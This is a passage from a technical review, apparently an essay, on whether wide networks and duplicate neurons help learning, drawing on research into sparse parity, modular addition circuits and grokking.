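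With 50 switches, four of them live, there are 230,300 possible sets of live switches. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so about 18 examples are enough to leave only one or two candidates. Finding the right set is much harder than collecting enough information to identify it. If the examples contain no errors, a learner can solve for the set with ordinary algebra. With even a little noise, researchers believe that every method needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to some multiple of k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number of live ones. That is not much better than trying every set. Parity is therefore a favourable case for parallel search, because there is only one rule to find and a partly correct set predicts no better than chance.

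### How one neuron can reveal the live switches

Gradient descent can solve the puzzle anyway, because the slope for a neuron's weights contains a faint signal that the loss doesn't. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain this with a single neuron whose incoming weights all start at 1. It outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is active when more switches are at +1 than at −1. Let M(x) be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. If training rewards agreement between the neuron and the light, the update to weight i is proportional to

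⟨y · xᵢ · M(x)⟩,

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over all settings of the switches.

If switch i is live, xᵢ appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels out, leaving a product of k − 1 switches. If it isn't live, the result is a product of k + 1 switches. Any such product would average zero over all settings, but only the settings in which +1 has the majority contribute to the neuron's updates, and this moves the average slightly away from zero. The shift is usually larger for the shorter product, so the weights of live switches get larger updates. The difference in the size of the shift is called the Fourier gap because these averages are coefficients in the Fourier expansion of M, which writes M as a sum of products of inputs.

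The gap is small. With 51 switches (an odd number avoids ties), four of them live, the average is about 0.00115 in size for a live switch and 0.00007 for any other. A learner has to estimate these averages from examples, and with m examples the random error is about 0.7/√m. It takes nearly 400,000 examples to bring the error down to the size of a live switch's average. With n switches, k of them live, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1).

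### With unlimited data, width soon stops helping

Barak and colleagues trained networks on new random examples at every step. They tried 15 designs, from single neurons with unusual activation functions to networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, on parity problems with up to 30 input bits, of which up to four determined the answer. Each design solved each problem in at least a fifth of the trials with some learning rate. In most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

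The timing of the runs doesn't fit blind luck, although that pattern looks like it. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first step as on any later one, so some of the million runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they were trained on different examples. During the long plateau, the weights on the live switches grew steadily, although this didn't show in the loss.

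The next experiments used widths from one neuron to 3 million, on puzzles with three live switches among 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. For 50 switches there are 19,600 possible sets of three, so the widest network had about 150 neurons for each set. Training time levelled off at large widths, whereas a network whose neurons tried sets at random would have found the answer almost at once. Further width mainly made very slow runs rarer.

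Parallel attempts save a lot of time only if some finish very early. Suppose an attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success at each step. The first success among 100 such attempts comes after about 200 steps on average. But if every attempt has to build up a signal for 15,000 to 25,000 steps, the fastest of 100 still takes about 15,000. Parity training with fresh data resembles the second case.

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues found a similar limit in a different task in their 2026 paper, *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. They analyse student networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. Each neuron squares its weighted sum of inputs, and each training example is used only once. Early in training, every student neuron aligns with the teacher independently, and its alignment grows exponentially. The neuron that starts best aligned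 determines how quickly training progresses. This is a parallel search, but it saves little time, because when alignment grows exponentially, the time saved by a head start grows only with the logarithm of that head start.

Let p be the number of student neurons, p* the number of teacher neurons, ε the typical size of the starting alignments and t the training time, with a learning rate that rises in proportion to p. The average fraction by which the loss has fallen is then

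4ε² (e^(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p + 2)).

The student's width p appears only in the denominator, so it doesn't affect the rate of exponential growth. With three teacher neurons and ε = 0.01, the formula implies that a 300-neuron student reaches a 10% drop in loss only about 8% sooner than a three-neuron student.

### With limited data, width buys lucky neurons

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about width than the 2022 parity paper, five of whose six authors also worked on it. Each network had a fixed set of examples to reuse. If a neuron's signal was too weak to stand out from the noise, no new examples would arrive to make it clearer, so it mattered whether any neuron had a stronger signal.

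The paper's theory uses sparse initialisation. Each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest, after which all its weights are free to change. Suppose s is 11 and a neuron's chosen inputs include all four live switches. Whether the neuron is active then depends on the balance of +1s and −1s among only 11 switches, so each switch has more influence. The average update is about 0.0137 for a live switch, 0.0059 for the other seven chosen inputs, and zero for the inputs that start with a weight of 0. The gap between live switches and the rest is about seven times larger than for a neuron connected to all the switches. Since the number of examples needed scales with the inverse square of the gap, this neuron needs only about a fiftieth as many as the fully connected one.

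About one neuron in 700 is lucky enough to cover the right four inputs, because its 11 active inputs contain 330 of the 230,300 possible sets of four from 50 inputs. A network with n neurons has no lucky neuron with probability (1 − 1/698)^n, which is about 37% for 700 neurons, 6% for 2,000 and 0.3% for 4,000. The table shows how the balance changes when each neuron starts with more active inputs.

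| Active inputs per neuron | Neurons that cover the four live switches | Width at which 6% of networks have no such neuron | Examples needed (11 inputs = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 700 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 21 | 1 in 38 | 107 | 4 |
| 31 | 1 in 7 | 19 | 12 |
| 50 | all | any width | about 50 |

These figures concern only finding the switches. One neuron of this type can't compute the product of four inputs, so a working network needs several. Edelman and colleagues prove a full result for s well above k, in which gradient descent learns the rule with probability 0.99 if the width r and the number of examples m are at least about

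r ∝ (n/s)^k and m ∝ (s/k)^(k−1) n² log n.

With four live switches, doubling s therefore divides the required width by 16 and multiplies the required data by eight. If s is a fixed share of n, the width doesn't have to grow with n, but the data must grow faster than n^(k+1). If s stays constant, the data grows only as n² log n and the width as n^k. The factor n² comes from the version of gradient descent used in the proof, and ignoring very small gradients would remove it.

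Neurons can also start with fewer active inputs than there are live switches. A neuron whose active inputs are two of the four live switches predicts the light no better than chance, but its gradient can point to the missing two. When s is below k, training needs a width of about (n/k)^s and about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. This result is less complete because it shows that one training step produces a subnetwork that roughly computes the rule, but not that the whole network goes on to learn it.

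The proof for this case deliberately pairs each neuron with a duplicate that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight. The two outputs cancel at the start. The duplicate is useful because its opposite sign makes the pair's first updates point in opposite directions, so one of the two neurons moves the right way.

### The bound on width, time, data and luck

A lower bound in the same paper limits what any such trade can achieve. Let r now be the number of adjustable weights, T the number of updates, τ the size of the error in each gradient and δ a probability. If

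rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, then for at least one set of live switches, training has a probability of at least 1 − δ of learning nothing about the set in its first T updates. About 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate gradients with error τ. For the hardest set, the chance of success is therefore at most about 2rTm/C(n, k), ignoring logarithmic factors.

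This formula is a lower bound, so it can show only that training fails with too few resources. It multiplies weights, updates and examples, which suggests that more of one can replace another, but it doesn't guarantee that a given training method can replace time with width. Gradient descent couldn't do so in the 3-million-neuron networks. The bound is also very loose for small puzzles. With 50 switches, four of them live, the threshold is half the number of possible sets, or 115,150. A network with 2,000 neurons has about 100,000 incoming weights, so it passes this threshold almost immediately.

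### What 200,000 training runs found

Edelman and colleagues tested the predictions in about 200,000 runs, on puzzles with 50 to 300 switches, of which three or four were live. The networks ranged from 10 to 100,000 neurons wide, and the data sets from 100 to 1 million examples. They trained 50 networks for each combination and counted a run as a success if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 updates.

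Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and usually took fewer updates. At some data sizes, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as width increased, with no sign that the wider networks were more likely to memorise. The pattern also held with ordinary starting weights, where every neuron is connected to every switch, so it doesn't depend on the sparse scheme in the proofs. Sparse starting weights helped further. Two active inputs per neuron worked best, though the researchers don't fully understand why.

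In some settings, networks that could learn from a moderate number of examples failed with more, then succeeded again with a great many. The dataset sizes at which they failed were sensitive to weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a related effect in Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on puzzles where half the switches were live. With a fixed number of updates, more distinct examples could slow learning enough to lower the final accuracy, even on the training examples. Ordinary fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. In one comparison, Transformers with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the updates did worse. Because all three changed at once, this isn't evidence that width was harmful, but it is a reason not to assume that the result for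 small two-layer networks holds everywhere.

Edelman and colleagues looked for the lucky neurons using the rewind procedure from lottery ticket research. They trained a 100-neuron network on a parity task with 50 inputs, five of them relevant, and gave each neuron two active inputs at the start. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights, and retrained them with new random seeds. These five learned quickly, while most sets of five neurons with new random starting weights did not.

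So the starting weights of the five mattered, but they almost certainly weren't all ideal. Among 100 random neurons, we would expect fewer than one to start with two live switches and about 18 to start with one. Several neurons with partly favourable weights probably combined to solve the puzzle. Because the test used fresh examples throughout, it shows that some neurons learn faster but doesn't directly test whether they need less data.

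The researchers also tried wide, sparsely initialised networks on 16 practical classification tasks with tabular data, such as credit records and physics measurements. Wider networks nearly always did better than narrower ones, particularly when data was scarce, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped. When trained on all the data, the best networks had lower error than random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on seven tasks, higher error on eight and the same error on one. With only 1% of the data, random forests did better on 14 of the 16. These results support the advice to use wide networks, but they don't show that lucky neurons caused the gains.

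### Why the two parity results agree

The two papers mostly measure different things. When training uses fresh data, every neuron keeps receiving new evidence, so a lucky neuron finishes somewhat earlier but an ordinary one also finishes. A second pass over a fixed data set adds no new evidence about the live switches, and a weak signal may never emerge from the noise. Whether the network learns the rule at all can then depend on whether it has a lucky neuron.

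Barak and colleagues found that width makes very slow runs rarer. Edelman and colleagues stopped every run after 100,000 updates, so a very slow run counted as a failure. Part of the higher success rate they found in wide networks is therefore probably due to the same drop in very slow runs.

Width therefore helps a search more when the attempts differ more. In the quadratic networks, neurons differed only in their head start, and width saved little time. Under sparse initialisation, a lucky neuron needs about a fiftieth of the data that a fully connected one does, so it is worth searching for.

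The neurons' incoming weights must also be able to change. A network whose weights move so little that the tangent-space approximation holds needs about n^k examples for sparse parity. *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* (Göring, Nam and colleagues) attributes the advantage of ordinary networks to training, which strengthens the weights on relevant inputs relative to the others. This explanation is consistent with the Fourier gap. A wide network that never learns to favour the relevant inputs can't benefit from a lucky start in the same way.

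### Two circuits that agree only on the training examples

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined the inside of a network with far more neurons than it needed. They trained a network of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of a sparse parity task with 40 input bits, three of which determine the answer, and repeated the experiment five times. The networks grokked, with accuracy on new examples eventually jumping from chance to 100%.

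Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons that determined the network's predictions by removing those with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large share of the network, but afterwards they depended on only six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before the jump, while weight decay shrank the rest. The researchers describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training examples and a sparse one that implements the general rule.

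The competing circuits aren't redundant, because they give the same answers only on the training examples. The six or eight surviving neurons probably aren't copies either. Three live switches have eight possible settings, and a network can compute the rule by giving each setting its own neuron. A variant of this method needs only six neurons. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the networks use one of these methods because the sizes match, but they didn't confirm it. Another method needs only four neurons, but none of the five runs found it, even with hundreds of extra neurons.

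### When duplicates cause the failure

In a related task, duplicates directly cause failure. Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, studied four clouds of data points in a high-dimensional space. Each of the two classes consists of two clouds on opposite sides of the centre. This is a noisy version of XOR, the parity of two inputs. A network needs at least one neuron for each cloud, and four can be enough.

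With exactly four neurons, training often fails because two or more of them move toward the same cloud and leave another uncovered. If each neuron moved toward a random cloud, four neurons would cover all four clouds 9% of the time, and ten would do so 78% of the time. Real neurons can also behave in other ways, such as becoming inactive, but in simulations of the training equations, wider networks still covered more clouds and made fewer errors, until the clouds overlapped too much for any of the networks to separate them.

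Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also tried a curriculum, in which easier examples come first. They began with the clouds three times as far from the centre and gradually moved them in. At moderate noise levels, this helped a four-neuron network cover more clouds. In much wider networks, the order of the examples made almost no difference because random starts already covered every cloud. In networks that classify deliberately corrupted pictures of clothes and objects, the curriculum's advantage also shrank once the networks were wide enough.

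This is the clearest case so far for the forum proposal to randomise duplicates. When two of four neurons share a cloud and another cloud has none, one of the pair is redundant, and re-drawing it gives it a chance to land in the empty cloud. That chance would be one in four under the simple random model, and a failed draw could be repeated. A wide network that already covers all the clouds has no empty cloud to fill. Re-drawing duplicates should therefore help most in narrow networks, although these have the fewest duplicates.

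### Duplicates or different draws

In sparse parity, extra neurons are useful when they are different random draws. The earlier network of 2,000 neurons with 11 active inputs each has no lucky neuron about 6% of the time. If it consisted of 200 distinct neurons with ten copies of each, it would have none about 75% of the time. Edelman and colleagues increased the number of neurons and the number of different draws together, so their experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

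Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, make the distinction precise. They define effective width as the smallest number of functions that can be combined to approximate the outputs of all the hidden neurons to a chosen accuracy. Ten identical neurons have an effective width of one. For an idealised learner with non-negative starting weights, they show that a parity rule becomes detectable when

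N × R ≈ n^(k−1),

where N is the number of fresh examples and R is the effective width. The relation leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. Within its range, ten times as much variety among the neurons can replace nine-tenths of the data, but ten times as many copies can replace none of it.

Two neurons can also be duplicates for a particular task even if their weights and outputs differ. Reversing the signs of some of a neuron's incoming weights changes what it computes, but not how strongly its gradient responds to any possible set of live switches. The altered neuron is therefore just another copy for discovering the rule, but a method that searched for duplicates by comparing weights or outputs would miss it.

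The same work gives a reason to doubt that a single neuron has to cover all four live switches. A neuron that covers three of them gets a signal about the fourth, so four such neurons, each missing a different switch, can together identify the whole set. With 50 switches and 11 active inputs per neuron, about one neuron in 119 covers any given three. A network of 600 random neurons has about a 97% chance of covering all four groups of three live switches, while it takes 2,000 neurons to have a 94% chance that at least one covers all four switches. Singh and colleagues use a special update rule to combine these partial signals, and ordinary gradient descent may not combine them as well.

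Neurons that start with the same feature can also develop differently during training. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weight by a positive number and dividing its incoming weights by the same number preserves its contribution to the output but can change how fast it learns. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), all the neurons start with the same feature and the same contribution, but training makes some specialise and others redundant. Anyone who re-drew such neurons would need to consider the balance between their incoming and outgoing weights as well as the feature they detect.

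Good draws are no longer scarce beyond a certain width. Bebchuk and Shavit compared several rules for choosing which connections to keep in networks trained on logical formulas. The choice of rule mattered in small networks, but with 128 to 256 hidden neurons all the rules gave nearly perfect accuracy, which left little for additional variety to improve.

More variety among neurons also makes memorising easier. Singh and colleagues point out that once the effective width exceeds the number of training examples, a network may be able to fit them all by adjusting only its outgoing weights, before any neuron has found the inputs that determine the parity. Replacing duplicate neurons with distinct ones can push a network past that point. Edelman and colleagues saw no harm from this in networks of up to 100,000 neurons, but they trained all of them with weight decay, which discourages solutions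 that depend on large weights.

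## Modular addition: one strategy at several frequencies

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus, as the hours on a clock face wrap around at twelve. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and with p = 31, 20 + 15 gives 4. A network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to choose among p possible answers. Researchers often use the task to study grokking, because they can train a network on some of the pairs and watch for when it starts getting the others right.

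Like sparse parity, modular addition has a single rule. But trained networks usually run several versions of the same strategy in parallel, and these look much like the redundant circuits described in the forum comment.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the strategy by studying the weights and internal signals of small trained networks. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times one goes round the circle when counting from 0 to p. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles u and v with the school identity

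cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching one for sines. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums above p wrap round automatically.

The network then scores every candidate answer c by how well its angle matches the angle of the sum, and adds up the results:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k in use.

If p is prime, each cosine equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle, so there are 15 different frequencies for p = 31.

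### Three frequencies against three copies

With p = 31 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/31), or about 0.98, so the gap is only 0.02. Every other frequency has the same smallest gap, but different wrong answers come that close. At frequency 4, a step of 8 numbers goes once round the circle and lands just past the start, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right one. For 20 + 15, which is 4 modulo 31, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 3 and 5 at frequency 1, and 12 and 27 at frequency 4.

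Adding frequencies therefore helps a great deal. The table shows how much higher the correct answer scores than some of the closest wrong answers when a network uses frequencies 4, 5 and 7 (figures rounded).

| Distance of the wrong answer from the right one | Lead at frequency 4 | Lead at frequency 5 | Lead at frequency 7 | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
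| 8 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 2.45 |
| 13 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 |

With three different frequencies, the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer is 1.63, about 80 times the lead with one frequency. Three copies of the same frequency would give 0.06. Removing one of the three frequencies cuts the smallest lead to between 0.26 and 0.49, depending on which one is removed.

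The difference matters because networks turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose the network can multiply its cosines by amounts that add up to 10. The right answer gets a probability of 25% if all 10 goes to a single frequency or is split among three copies of it, and 98% if the 10 is split equally among frequencies 4, 5 and 7.

Each extra circuit separates answers that the others leave nearly tied, so it isn't just a spare copy. In a network without noise, though, one frequency would rank the right answer first every time, so all but one of the circuits would count as redundant if we measured only accuracy. The others no longer look redundant if we measure the loss or account for the noise in real networks, which can easily exceed a lead of 0.02.

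Removal experiments on trained networks agree with the calculation. Nanda and colleagues' main network, a one-layer Transformer with p = 113, used five of the 56 available frequencies. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same strategy but with three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

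### Two methods at once

The same network shows how the general method takes over from memorising. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then looked at when in training the five frequencies it ended up with had started to matter. One measure is how much worse the network does on its training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Another is how well it does with only those five.

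The network memorised the training answers within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies hurt performance more and more, and using only those frequencies gave increasingly accurate answers. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, the networks never grokked.

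This account has held up. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as a general circuit that grows during the plateau and takes over because weight decay favours the more efficient of two circuits. That explanation also led researchers to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed this prediction.

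The LessWrong post that prompted the comment about redundant circuits used these results to argue that a network can start learning one algorithm before it has finished learning another. The post disputed a common view of training, in which a network finishes memorising, then drifts among low-loss memorising solutions until it happens to reach a path to the general method.

The measurements support the argument, but the general circuit started later than the post suggests. The main network didn't use its final frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs. The timing may depend on the set-up. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 and found a noisy version of the frequency pattern already in place when memorisation ended.

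The overlap between memorising and generalising is also weaker than the commenter had in mind. A memorised table of answers can't predict the answers for unseen pairs, so it isn't a rival hypothesis about the rule. The closest thing to a parallel search in these networks is the competition among frequencies.

### Which frequencies last

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed all 29 frequencies during training in networks with p = 59. These networks represent each input number by an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable numbers that starts out random. The initial embeddings can be written as a mixture of circles at all the frequencies, in roughly similar amounts. After 30,000 training steps, usually only three to five circles were left, and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing.

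Frequencies that started stronger were more likely to survive training. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, redrawing everything else. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they made a single frequency much stronger than the rest by hand, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

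Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier predicted survival from starting strength and early growth with 83.8% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret. If four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the test included similar numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies.

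More circles survived as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, which Ding and colleagues call an increase in redundancy. Stronger weight decay left fewer circles. Without weight decay, every frequency survived but the network failed to generalise, so having many versions of the strategy is not enough.

Size can also help more directly, in a way that doesn't depend on duplicates. When Ding and colleagues froze the random embedding and trained only the rest of the network, test loss was much lower if the embedding had more than 59 numbers. With at least p random numbers per input, some weighted sum gives a perfect circle at any frequency, so the later layers only have to learn the right weights.

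### Population equations

Ding and colleagues compare frequencies to species that live on limited resources. They first tried equations of the kind ecologists use for predators and prey, which multiply the sizes of two populations. With so many adjustable terms, these fitted the data closely but became unstable when used to compute a whole training run. A simpler set worked better:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, summed over all frequencies j,

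where xᵢ is the strength of frequency i, and Aᵢⱼ and bᵢ are constants fitted to the run. If Aᵢⱼ is negative, a strong frequency j holds back frequency i, and if it is positive, j helps i grow. The fit remained good when most of the constants were forced to zero, and it contained both kinds of pair.

The equations describe the first 1,000 steps of a run, after which weight decay dominates. They are weaker evidence of competition than the ecological comparison suggests, because Ding and colleagues fitted them to completed runs and point out that linear equations are unsurprising for a wide network whose weights move little. The experiments that changed starting strengths by hand are better evidence, because those changes altered the outcome.

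### Are two circles enough?

Removing circles from these networks gave much the same result as the calculation for p = 31. With only one circle left, the networks couldn't do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

But two frequencies can be enough if they are the right ones. Ding and colleagues trained a network, noted its two strongest final frequencies, then deleted all the others from its initial embedding and trained again. The new network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with only those two frequencies, and did so sooner than the original. Starting with two random frequencies worked badly, and the network rebuilt others until it had at least three. A network that started with only the strongest frequency ended up with four.

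This is fairly good evidence that a wide choice of starting frequencies helps. Its limitation, as with the lottery ticket experiments, is that finding which two frequencies to keep took a full training run. The result also suggests that a third or fourth circle is partly insurance. Ding and colleagues suspect that their networks simply favour redundant solutions.

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) applied the lottery ticket procedure to modular addition, deleting 60% of the weights of a network that had grokked. When retrained from its starting weights, the smaller network began to generalise at almost the same time as it fitted the training pairs. Subnetworks taken before the original had grokked didn't fully generalise. Full networks with equally small weights were no faster, and neither were networks pruned to the same size by other methods, so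 the choice of connections seems to matter. But as in Wentworth's objection, much of the learning may happen in choosing those connections. Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorising network into a generalising one by deleting connections without changing the remaining weights.

### Neurons that share a frequency

Many neurons also respond to the same frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 433 of the 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to one frequency, and for 44 of them it was frequency 14. Neurons that share a frequency are closer to what most people would call duplicates.

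He and colleagues explain how such groups form and what they contribute. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be the mismatch between their phases (a phase is the point at which a wave starts). For neurons that square their input and start with small weights, the early growth is

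dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A frequency that starts strong and well aligned grows fastest, and the further ahead it gets, the faster its lead grows, until it dominates the neuron. At this stage, the process runs separately in each neuron. Pinson describes a similar competition between neurons, but here the competition is between frequencies within one neuron.

Neurons in the same group usually end up with different phases. Each neuron's output contains the cosine that identifies the right answer, plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, averaging over the group cancels the unwanted terms and keeps the useful cosine. Exact copies of one neuron would all have the same phase, so their unwanted terms wouldn't cancel.

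He and colleagues measured how variety in frequency and phase affects the loss by setting the weights of 128-neuron networks directly, for p = 23. With evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11. When the networks had every frequency but phases from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from treating all 23 answers as equally likely.

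A fixed number of neurons works far better spread across different frequencies than repeating the same one. This favours the proposal to randomise duplicates, but the calculation compares only finished networks and doesn't show whether training would reach the better ones. Giving a neuron a random new phase could also disrupt the cancellation within its group. It would be better to move whole balanced groups to an unused frequency than to re-randomise individual neurons that look alike.

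### Making every neuron take part

A study from November 2026 changed the mix of frequencies by altering the training method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the pairs for p = 31. They measured how evenly the first layer shared the work by its effective number of neurons,

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

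where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training gave about 154, and left about 84 neurons nearly unused.

Their intervention rescales the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights. If gⱼ is that gradient, |gⱼ| its length and ḡ the average length in the layer, the new gradient is

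(gⱼ/|gⱼ|) · ((1 − β)|gⱼ| + βḡ).

At β = 0 the gradients are unchanged, and at β = 1 all neurons get gradients of equal length in their original directions. Raising β from 0 to 1 increased the effective number from 154 to 254.

The reason is weight decay. The size of an update from Adam, the training method, depends little on the overall size of the signal it receives. A neuron whose gradient is small compared with its weight decay therefore still gets a full-sized update, most of which shrinks its weights. To check this, Sager and colleagues adjusted only each neuron's decay, leaving the gradients unchanged, and the work spread just as evenly. When they rescaled gradient and decay together, the effect disappeared.

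The equalised networks also depended on more frequencies. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer, kept only the strongest ones and measured accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Frequencies kept | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after equalised training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

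Removing the four strongest frequencies left the ordinary networks with 44% accuracy and the equalised ones with 73%. In both kinds of network, keeping or removing the strongest frequencies affected accuracy more than keeping or removing random ones, so the equalised networks still relied on some frequencies more than others.

### More frequencies, no better generalisation

Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with the extra variety. With 2,048 neurons per layer, ordinary and equalised networks both reached 99.8%, although their effective numbers were 332 and 2,046. Ordinary training already found the general solution, which left almost no room for improvement in either comparison. We therefore can't tell from this study whether equalising would help runs that otherwise fail.

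The equalised networks averaged 77% accuracy across random deletions of up to 80% of the first layer, compared with 67% for ordinary networks. But they were harder to compress. Removing the weakest neurons first, Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the neurons in an ordinary network before accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% in an equalised one.

Equalising did more harm when the networks had to learn something new. Ordinary networks already trained on modular addition learned modular subtraction in 640 epochs, while equalised ones took 1,540, slightly longer than the 1,410 needed from scratch. Much of the difference came from the nearly unused neurons. In another set of runs, deleting them left addition intact but raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204. Nearly unused neurons can therefore be worth keeping, at least if the network will later learn a related task.

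The spread also shrank after Sager and colleagues returned equalised networks to ordinary training. The effective share of neurons fell from 99% to 72% over 30,000 epochs and was still falling. The effect of a single round of randomising might fade in the same way, since the same weight decay would keep weakening neurons with small gradients.

### Clock and pizza

None of this shows whether the equalised networks had learned a different strategy. The usual point of comparison is the pair of algorithms that Zhong and colleagues named the clock and the pizza. The clock is the method described so far, which adds the angles exactly. The pizza instead averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, which is enough to identify the sum, but it is close to the centre when the points are on nearly opposite sides. For one frequency, the pizza's score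 is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With p = 31 and frequency 1, two numbers that are 15 apart leave only 5% of the signal. At frequency 4, the same pair leaves 98%. A pizza network therefore has a further reason to use several frequencies, because each covers pairs that are weak in another.

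Sager and colleagues looked for this dependence on the difference and found almost none. Every network that grokked was above 0.97 on a scale where Zhong and colleagues had measured 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variation in the networks' output scores. The clock formula alone explained only 57% of that variation in ordinary networks and 42% in equalised ones, so the networks could also be computing something else. But the fitted cosines alone classified every unseen pair correctly, and the unexplained part mostly differed from seed to seed.

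Equalising gradients therefore led more neurons and more frequencies to take part in the same strategy. This diversity of frequency made the networks more robust, but it isn't the wider range of hypotheses that the forum commenter hoped for.

Researchers also dispute whether clock and pizza are different strategies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in every set. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the two kinds of network represent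 numbers in equivalent ways and use the same algorithm.

The disagreement is partly about how much implementation detail counts as part of a strategy. The clock and pizza algorithms have different weaknesses, so a network could gain from having both. But if they are two ways of carrying out one method, modular addition has only one known general strategy. In that case, experiments on it can test whether varied versions of a strategy help, but not whether training benefits from exploring different strategies.

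## Image classifiers: copied features and averaging

In modular addition, neurons that share a frequency are useful as a group because averaging them cancels their unwanted terms. Networks that classify photographs seem to do something similar, but nobody can write down the rule for recognising a cat and check each neuron against it. Researchers therefore have to infer duplication statistically, by removing part of a layer and measuring how much information is lost.

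### Keeping a random part of the last layer

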